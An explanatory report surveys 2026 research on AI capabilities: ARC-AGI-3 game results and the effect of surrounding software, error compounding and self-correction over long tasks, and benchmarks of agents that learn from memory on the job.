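ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the September test the model wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gave the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for fighting and one to predict the guards' patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. In this way, Astra built and corrected a working model of the game within one session.

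With the adapted set-up and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people, even after the models learned to finish the games.

The 99.9% run was still expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

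### Memory and other surrounding software

The clearest evidence about the causes of the rise comes from tests that change the software but keep the same model. OpenAI ran such a test in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored surprisingly badly. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

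OpenAI argued that tests should use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up allows fair comparisons (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Since September, ARC Prize has published both standard and adapted scores. The adapted score better reflects what a customer's model can do. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, although it may penalise those that learned to work with preserved reasoning.

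More elaborate software had an even larger effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's public score rose from 13.3% to 95.35% without any change to the weights. The 99% in the title came from two Claude models. In both cases, the team reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result, which raised the totals somewhat.

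Results on the public games can also depend on what the software's designers know about those games. In one early test, software built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but its score on a different game stayed at 0%. For this reason, ARC Prize does not rank systems by their public scores. The adapted set-up is much less affected by this problem because it uses general memory features and ARC Prize tests it on private games.

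### Longer reasoning and better models

Surrounding software can't explain the rise from 0.5% to 79% on the standard set-up. More reasoning before each move might explain it, and ARC Prize tested this by running GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
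| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Increasing the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score on the standard set-up, but the effort setting made little difference on the adapted one. Long reasoning seems to have largely substituted for memory, since the model on the standard set-up had to reconstruct at each move what it could otherwise have remembered. With the effort set to none, the model probably produced little private reasoning to preserve, so the summaries of earlier moves may have accounted for much of the adapted set-up's gain at that setting.

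Longer reasoning can't explain the difference between generations of models either. On the same set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort. Something in the newer model's training made it much better at these games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the earlier jump by Claude Opus 5 to stronger logical reasoning. This describes the improvement but not what in training produced it.

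### Practice on similar tasks

The companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and learn from the successful attempts. After practising on millions of them, it may no longer find a private puzzle very unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

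The first scores on the games support this suspicion. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles but only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55% in November. Skill at the puzzles evidently did not carry over well to the new format. But the games also require memory over many moves, which accounts for part of GPT-5.6's low score, so the gap does not isolate the effect of practice.

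Nobody has published evidence showing whether gains on ARC-AGI-3 come from practice on similar games or from a more general improvement. The companies had 25 public games to imitate and several months to do it. The private games offer some protection against this, because ARC Prize treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. A better test would give the same models a new kind of game released after their training ended. In the nearest example so far, which was informal, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but it is a sequel to one that the model probably knew.

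A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would still have to discover the rules of each new one, much as the small transformers in the number experiments had to work out new functions of a familiar kind. If Astra had practised this way, its result would still show a real ability to learn new games of that kind, but it would be weaker evidence about tasks that don't resemble them.

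ARC Prize does not claim that the result amounts to artificial general intelligence. The same action always has the same effect in these games, and every game has a definite goal. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result impressive and welcomes the model's use of symbolic notes. He mainly questions how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

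## Long tasks in which one mistake leads to more

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a player with a wrong theory soon sees it fail. Longer tasks often give no such signal, and one mistake can affect everything that follows. Models that answer without reasoning first make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes. Reasoning models resisted this effect in a simple arithmetic task. But even models from 2026 often do worse when a user spreads a request over several messages. They also correct their own work reliably only when the answer is easy to check.

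### Copying an expert

Robotics researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, for example by predicting how a human driver would steer. Suppose the program makes mistakes in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, and its training data doesn't show how to recover. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong.

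In a task with T steps, a first mistake at step 1 then leads to T mistakes, a first mistake at step 2 leads to T − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of at most ε, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.001, this gives about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and 20 in 200 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

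Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a learner to copy it.
2. Let the learner do the task and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
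4. Add these answers to the earlier data and train a new learner on all of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the learner that does best in a separate test.

The data now includes situations that follow the learner's own mistakes. The team proved that after enough rounds, the best learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where T is the task length. The error rate a learner can achieve on the situations that arise during training is ε, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

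In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a learner trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off the track. More laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and included few examples of recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner stopped falling off. In Super Mario Bros., plain copying often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the data had no examples of getting unstuck. DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where only the guess at the previous letter affects the next step. It raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

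A model can therefore learn in advance how to recover from mistakes, but it needs examples of the kinds it will make. A new environment may lead to mistakes that did not occur in training, much as new attackers found positions that the defended Go programs had not trained on. DAgger also requires an expert who can say what to do in every difficult situation. Reinforcement learning does not need this expert, because the model practises from situations it has reached itself and learns from rewards.

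### How far a small error rate goes

A simple model shows why long tasks are so demanding. Suppose that a system gets each step right with probability p and that a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The length at which this chance falls to s, called the horizon, is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Horizon for 50% success | Horizon for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
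| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to argue that small improvements in accuracy matter more than they seem to. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single questions, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. When the error rate is already low, halving it doubles the horizon. The research organisation METR had found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. If the number of steps grows in proportion to task length, halving the error rate per step every seven months would be enough to produce this trend.

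The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. The real horizon is shorter if accuracy falls during the task and longer if the system can correct itself. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, therefore treats the formula as a baseline for comparison and not as an established law. It cites tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went badly off course and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

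### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model has to add its number to a running total. If the user sends "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and then "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

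In the first experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B (32 billion weights), had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. The models made almost no errors when the team tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately. The difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the smaller ones also had all the information they needed.

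Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The team counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the team rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

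If all the earlier answers are correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. Any further drop when more of those answers are wrong must come from the mistakes, because the length is the same. Both effects appeared in the experiment. Length had almost no effect on very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct. But their accuracy still dropped as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

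This probably happens because language models learn from their original training to continue a text in the most plausible way, and a conversation full of wrong sums plausibly continues with another wrong sum. In-context learning probably depends on the same tendency, which helps when the prompt contains good examples and does harm when it contains the model's own bad answers.

### What reasoning changes

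Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results instead of plausible continuations. Another possible reason is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The reasoning the team inspected did not refer to earlier answers. The experiment can't show which explanation matters more.

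Google's Gemma3 models remained sensitive to planted errors even when told to think step by step, although this test was harder to control because the team had to write artificial reasoning for the earlier turns. The team also asked models to recheck their previous total at every turn. This helped Gemma3 early on, but the extra text filled its context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

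Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, none of the models they tried got beyond about six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step, not counting any mistakes it corrected before answering.

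To see whether self-conditioning matters outside arithmetic, the team searched annotated agent failures on three benchmarks for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They found this pattern in about 48% of failures on household tasks in a text-based simulation, 33% on online shopping and 20% on questions for a general assistant. These are rough estimates, because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of judgement, and an agent may repeat a mistake only because it doesn't know what else to do.

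### Requests spread over several messages

In an ordinary conversation, the first mistake may come from missing information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one instruction, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will give three hours. The right answer is five, because melting leaves Jay with only 12 more snowballs each hour.

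Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, models scored 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across messages than when they got it all at once. Models given all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instructions lost little information. The problem appeared even in conversations with just two messages. The models kept most of their ability but became much less reliable. For a typical instruction, the score in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled.

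The models often proposed a full solution before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions and relied too heavily on that first attempt. The performance of two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. This finding is compatible with the running-sum results, because in that task the model had all the information it needed and only had to avoid copying its past errors. In these conversations, it had to notice that information was missing and later give up its own guess.

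When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. It averaged 90.9% when the user gave all the pieces in a single opening message. Since the model had the same information in both cases, the earlier exchange was probably still misleading it.

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards, and the average loss fell to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 still did badly, but that rewriting the user's scattered messages as one explicit instruction helped.

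Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back from answering while information was missing, then to answer as they would have answered the complete instruction. This closed most of the gap, so the models evidently already had the ability.

These results don't show how much of the loss comes from a model's own earlier replies. Li, Li and colleagues (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller sample, padding the replacements to the original replies' length gave almost the same result, so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation.

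The average effect was small, but some effects were large. The team picked 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction, then replaced one reply at a time and had the model continue from there. Most replacements changed nothing, but 64% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates the harm, because every conversation in the sample had gone badly, each had about six chances to improve, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. In a check with one of the models, however, replacing replies helped more than generating them again.

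### Asking a model to check its own work

The horizon formula would not apply to a model that could find and fix its own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked several models to review their answers and try again without any outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. When the team used the correct answers to stop the reviews as soon as GPT-4 was right, its accuracy rose to 97.5%.

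The arithmetic is unfavourable for a model that is usually right. If its accuracy is a, and a review fixes a share f of its wrong answers but spoils a share b of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × b

A model with 95% accuracy that fixes half of its mistakes gains 2.5 percentage points, but it loses that gain if it also changes 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Access to the correct answers helped because it kept the models from changing answers that were already right.

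The results of a 2026 study depended on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues gave five newer models logic puzzles that required choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions. Such puzzles can be very hard to solve, but checking a solution is easy. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, on these puzzles and on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult reasoning benchmark.

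| Model | Logic puzzles, first answer | Logic puzzles, revised | Multiple choice, first answer | Multiple choice, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

Every model improved on the logic puzzles, and revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. Gemini 3 Pro gained little overall, perhaps because it already checks its work while reasoning.

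Part of the benefit may come from the extra computation. Huang and colleagues had found that when copies of GPT-3.5 debated a maths problem, they did worse than a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting.

### Whether better models make deeper errors

Chen and colleagues discuss the possibility that self-correction will become less effective as models improve. The idea comes from *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), in which Li asked three older models to correct their wrong answers to school maths problems. GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 29%, but DeepSeek, by far the most accurate of the three, fixed only 17%. Li suggests that weak models mostly make calculation errors, which they can catch by checking, while strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the question.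 A model that misreads a question may well misread it again when it checks the answer.

The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed 5 of them, so three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The models also classified their own errors. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong answers as wrong and DeepSeek 57%, but Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10%, and probably fixed others just by solving the problem again. Each model's errors came from different problems, and the problems a strong model gets wrong are likely to be harder. A fairer test would give every model the same set of wrong solutions.

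The results from Stav and colleagues also show no consistent link between a model's strength and how well it corrects itself. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the table, fixed all of its few errors on the logic puzzles, whereas the others fixed 50% to 74% of theirs. On the multiple-choice questions it fixed 25%, near the top of the others' range. It ranked last only on BBEH's open-ended questions, where it fixed 9% and the others fixed 14% to 24%. How easy an answer is to check seems to predict self-correction better than the model's strength does.

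### Tests, tools and fresh contexts

Tests help because they provide information that the model may lack about its own work. They can also divide a long task into shorter ones. A system with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Suppose that a perfect test follows every ten steps, and that the system can undo a failed block and try it once more. A single attempt at a block succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so the whole task succeeds with a probability of

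(1 − (1 − 0.904)²)¹⁰ ≈ 91%

Real tests are less reliable. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of a well-known programming benchmark in which 31% of accepted solutions passed only because the tests were too weak. The calculation also assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, which is doubtful if the failed attempt is still in the context.

Tools can take over some of the steps. For example, a short program could add up thousands of numbers without the small chance of error that a language model has at each addition. But the model has to choose the right tool and give it the right input every time, so the remaining steps can still go wrong.

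A fresh context removes the mistakes that a model might copy or rely on. In the running-sum task, accuracy improved when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, because the model needs only the latest total from its history. Most tasks depend on more than that, so a person or a program has to choose what to carry over. Chen and colleagues describe systems that give each part of a task its own context, which keeps an error in one part from affecting the others. They also cite evidence that automatic summaries can drop safety rules the agent received at the start. A summary or saved note can also carry a mistaken belief into the next context, or even into a new task.

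None of these measures helps much when a mistake is irreversible, and DAgger's guarantee is also weakest in that case. If an agent sends a payment twice, a test that runs afterward can detect the error, but the money has already left the account. Irreversible actions therefore have to be checked before the agent takes them.

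## Agents that must learn on the job

Agents with fixed weights get better at a job by doing it, but the improvement is usually modest and often stops early. A new employee who answers questions about a company's database soon learns where everything is and works faster. A language model can do this only with saved notes or records of its earlier work. In the most careful test so far, the best agent kept the full record of its work, without any special memory software, and achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement.

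Researchers use the term continual learning when an agent improves through a sequence of experiences while keeping what it learned before. One early example is *CLIN* (2023), an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that did simulated science tasks and wrote down what it learned. These notes raised its score on the first attempt at a new kind of task by 13 points.

### Six jobs with something to discover

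*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six jobs. Each job has hidden patterns that a model can't know from its training but can discover by doing the job.

- Fixing 19 bugs in two code repositories: where the relevant code is and how to run the tests.
- Answering 40 questions about a database: what the tables and columns mean.
- Estimating survival with a fictional disease from 20 sets of patient data: which traits matter across studies.
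- Forecasting furniture sales in 12 successive years: how demand grows for each type of product and city.
- Playing 120 hands of poker: how each opponent, which follows fixed rules, can be beaten.
- Mapping radio transmitters from 90 scans: which ones exist but are temporarily silent.

The database holds Amazon product reviews under deliberately obscure names. An agent has to find out that "g2" stands for electronics and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases. It also has to learn that electronics prices are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

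1 − (number of queries) / 15

An agent that needs four queries scores 0.73. Once it knows the tables, it may need only one, which scores 0.93.

After question 20, a migration changes the database without warning. Updated electronics prices appear in a new column, but the old column remains, so an old query still runs and returns outdated prices. The migration also adds the suffix "_legacy" to one table's name, removes some of its rows, and creates a new table to replace it. The agent has to notice which parts of its knowledge are now false and keep the rest.

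### The gain measure

A strong model can score well on these jobs without learning anything from them. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each agent twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start before every assignment. The normalised gain is

(score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

An agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, when the maximum is 1.0, has a normalised gain of

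(0.55 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 25%

Dividing the increase in an agent's score by its room for improvement makes strong and weak agents easier to compare. An agent that rises from 0.80 to 0.84 has a gain of 20%, because 0.04 is a fifth of the remaining 0.20.

An agent can also show a high gain because it started very poorly. On the survival estimates, one agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a large gain, from about −1.58 to −0.78, but still had the worst score of all. The benchmark therefore also reports a normalised reward, which uses GPT-5.4's score without memory in place of each agent's own.

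Asawa and colleagues ran the version without memory only once per job, so their reported ranges for the gain leave out chance variation in that baseline. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) reduces this problem by averaging five runs without memory.

### Plain context and memory systems

The simplest agents kept the whole conversation in the context and dropped text only when the context was full. Others used one of three memory systems. The first is a notepad, in which the model keeps its own notes and updates them at every turn. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each assignment. The team also tested Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents that summarise long conversations automatically. The table shows averages over the six jobs, with the cost of one full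 run.

| Memory | Model | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
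| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

With GPT-5.4, plain context earned a higher reward than Mem0 on four of the six jobs, than ACE on four, and than the notepad on all six. But Mem0 matched plain context in overall gain and cost, and the ranges near the top of the table overlap. The results therefore support the claim that memory systems had no clear advantage more strongly than the claim that they were all worse.

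The radio job shows the benefit of memory most clearly. A single scan can't reveal a silent transmitter, so every agent scored about 0.22 out of 1 without memory. GPT-5.4 reached 0.51 with plain context but stayed at 0.22 with ACE.

Memory sometimes hurt performance. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) without memory but only 115 with its notepad. The opponent changes several times during the job, so notes about an earlier opponent may have misled the model.

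Asawa and colleagues report that agents often clung to early wrong beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were incorrect. Some agents also overreacted to the latest feedback. One decided it had forecast too many sales of a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales for the next five years. A year later, it decided it had forecast too few and predicted growth of 16% a year. In the survival job, another agent had seen data on family history and education in earlier studies. When a new study lacked those variables, the agent assumed the patient groups they defined didn't apply and gave the same estimates for 28 of the 36 groups.

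*Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first release of the benchmark also had flaws. In the bug-fixing job, an agent could look up later fixes in the repository's history, and the tests meant to be hidden were already in place when it started. In the sales job, agents could keep files from one year to the next, so some of the gain there may have come from saved programs rather than the memory system under test.

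### Stability and plasticity

An agent can gain by applying old knowledge to a new situation or by adapting quickly once it is there. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues divided each job into stages, such as the database before and after the migration. Stability is the gain from the first assignment of each stage, when the agent has only its earlier experience. Plasticity is the gain from all later assignments, and the two add up to the total gain.

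Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability, but it adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated work within the same stage. These results suggest that written notes can help an agent carry knowledge across a change, even if the notes lose details the agent needs later.

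However, the stability figures depend on very few assignments. The database job has only two stages, and the agent has nothing to remember at the start of the first, so the job's stability score depends on a single question in each run.

### Newer models and mixed work

Philip and colleagues at Meta repeated the six jobs in October 2026 with newer models and without the flaws they had found. They added 97 customer-service conversations at a bank and mixed all the assignments together, as might happen in a company where one agent does several jobs. The table shows the average reward, where 1 is the maximum. For the original six jobs, 0 is the published score of GPT-5.4 without memory.

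| Model | No memory | One shared history | Sorted histories | Sorted, with a choice of memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

A single shared history had worked best when the jobs were separate, but its average normalised gain was now only 1.5%. The gain rose to 22.2% when the model read each new assignment and chose which earlier history to continue, or started a new one. Letting it also choose among five memory systems, including statistical programs for numerical data, raised the gain to 28.0% and cost 65% to 72% less than the shared history.

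Part of the improvement may come from having more memory. The shared history could hold 100,000 tokens, while each sorted history could hold 100,000. The team had also selected the five memory systems while experimenting on the same six jobs, so the systems may suit other work less well.

*LifeMem* (2026) also found that mixing tasks lowers performance. Its memory system scored 44.1 with GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6 when they came in random order. Holding back new experiences until five of the same kind had accumulated recovered about 45% of the loss.

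None of the studies in this section tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Both models learned far better than their predecessors within a single ARC-AGI-3 game, so they may also learn better from one assignment to the next.

### How far practice carries over

Experience helped agents in three other tests from 2026, but the results conflict on what improves. The most favourable results come from *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents worked through 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise reusable instructions, called skills. Agents did better working in sequence than starting afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field.

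The written skills added little to the gain from keeping earlier tasks and feedback in the context. In a comparison of two models in three fields, the average score was 0.47 with a fresh start, 0.57 with skills and 0.57 with only the earlier tasks and feedback. Skills helped most with fixed procedures and strict output formats, while plain context often did better on open-ended questions. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, wrote more skills than the others but reused them less often.

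*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on simulated household tasks, which they did by choosing from a list of actions. The agents practised on two simple tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, before attempting a harder one, such as tidying a room. Without practice, they succeeded on 8% of the harder tasks on average. This rose to 35% when they had a full record of the practice and 30% when they had a written summary.

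More practice did not consistently improve results further. In the two agents the team examined more closely, a single practice task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, and practising on up to six tasks made no clear further difference. The agents mainly became less likely to choose actions that were impossible at that moment. They may have learned how the simulator works during the first practice task, leaving less to learn from later ones.

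*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that experience saves agents time but doesn't reliably improve their final results. Five agents worked on series of related machine-learning problems, with about 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files, and the other started afresh on each problem. After a quarter of the time, the agents with memory led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

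Only Sonnet 4.6 ended clearly better with memory, by 7.6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each ended less than a point worse. They already scored about 80 without memory, compared with 70 for Sonnet 4.6, so they had less room to improve. Most of the head start came from submitting a first working solution sooner. Apart from three repeated runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the main comparison used only one pair of runs per agent and series, so small differences don't mean much.

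The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses more realistic work but provides less evidence about learning. Professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each. In one, an engineer lists the bug fixes that affect a chip, then needs that list to test the chip, repair it and write warnings for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise a failed submission once. It passed all five assignments in 23.3% of the series.

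Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels and between 66% and 85% of the later levels it reached, but one failure ended the series, so the low completion rate does not show that the agent failed to learn. The developers did not compare the agents with versions whose memory they reset, and they acknowledge that measuring how much retained knowledge helped would require this comparison.

A test can also underestimate how much memory helps if its tasks have little in common. To avoid this, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built the series of tasks in *AGENTCL* so that parts of earlier solutions are useful later. They found that such series distinguish good memory designs from bad ones better than ordinary series do. This fits the results from Meta, where the same kind of history was valuable or nearly worthless depending on which tasks it contained.

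### Whether better notes and longer contexts are enough

Much of the evidence suggests that current agents could learn far more without changing their weights. Sorting the histories more than doubled the reward of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a perfect sorting by job, with a fixed memory system for each job, would have added only 0.014 to its best result. On the *Continual Learning Exam*, six models cleared an average of 28.2% of levels with one agent program and 16.8% with another. The programs differ in more than memory, but the gap shows how much the software around a model can matter. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position* and call modular memory the key to continual learning.

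The source of the notes also matters. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent based on Mistral Large solved 6.4% of 97 tasks without memory, 10.3% after learning from its own experience, and 17.0% after instruction. An agent that learns slowly by itself may still benefit from a colleague who tells it what to remember.

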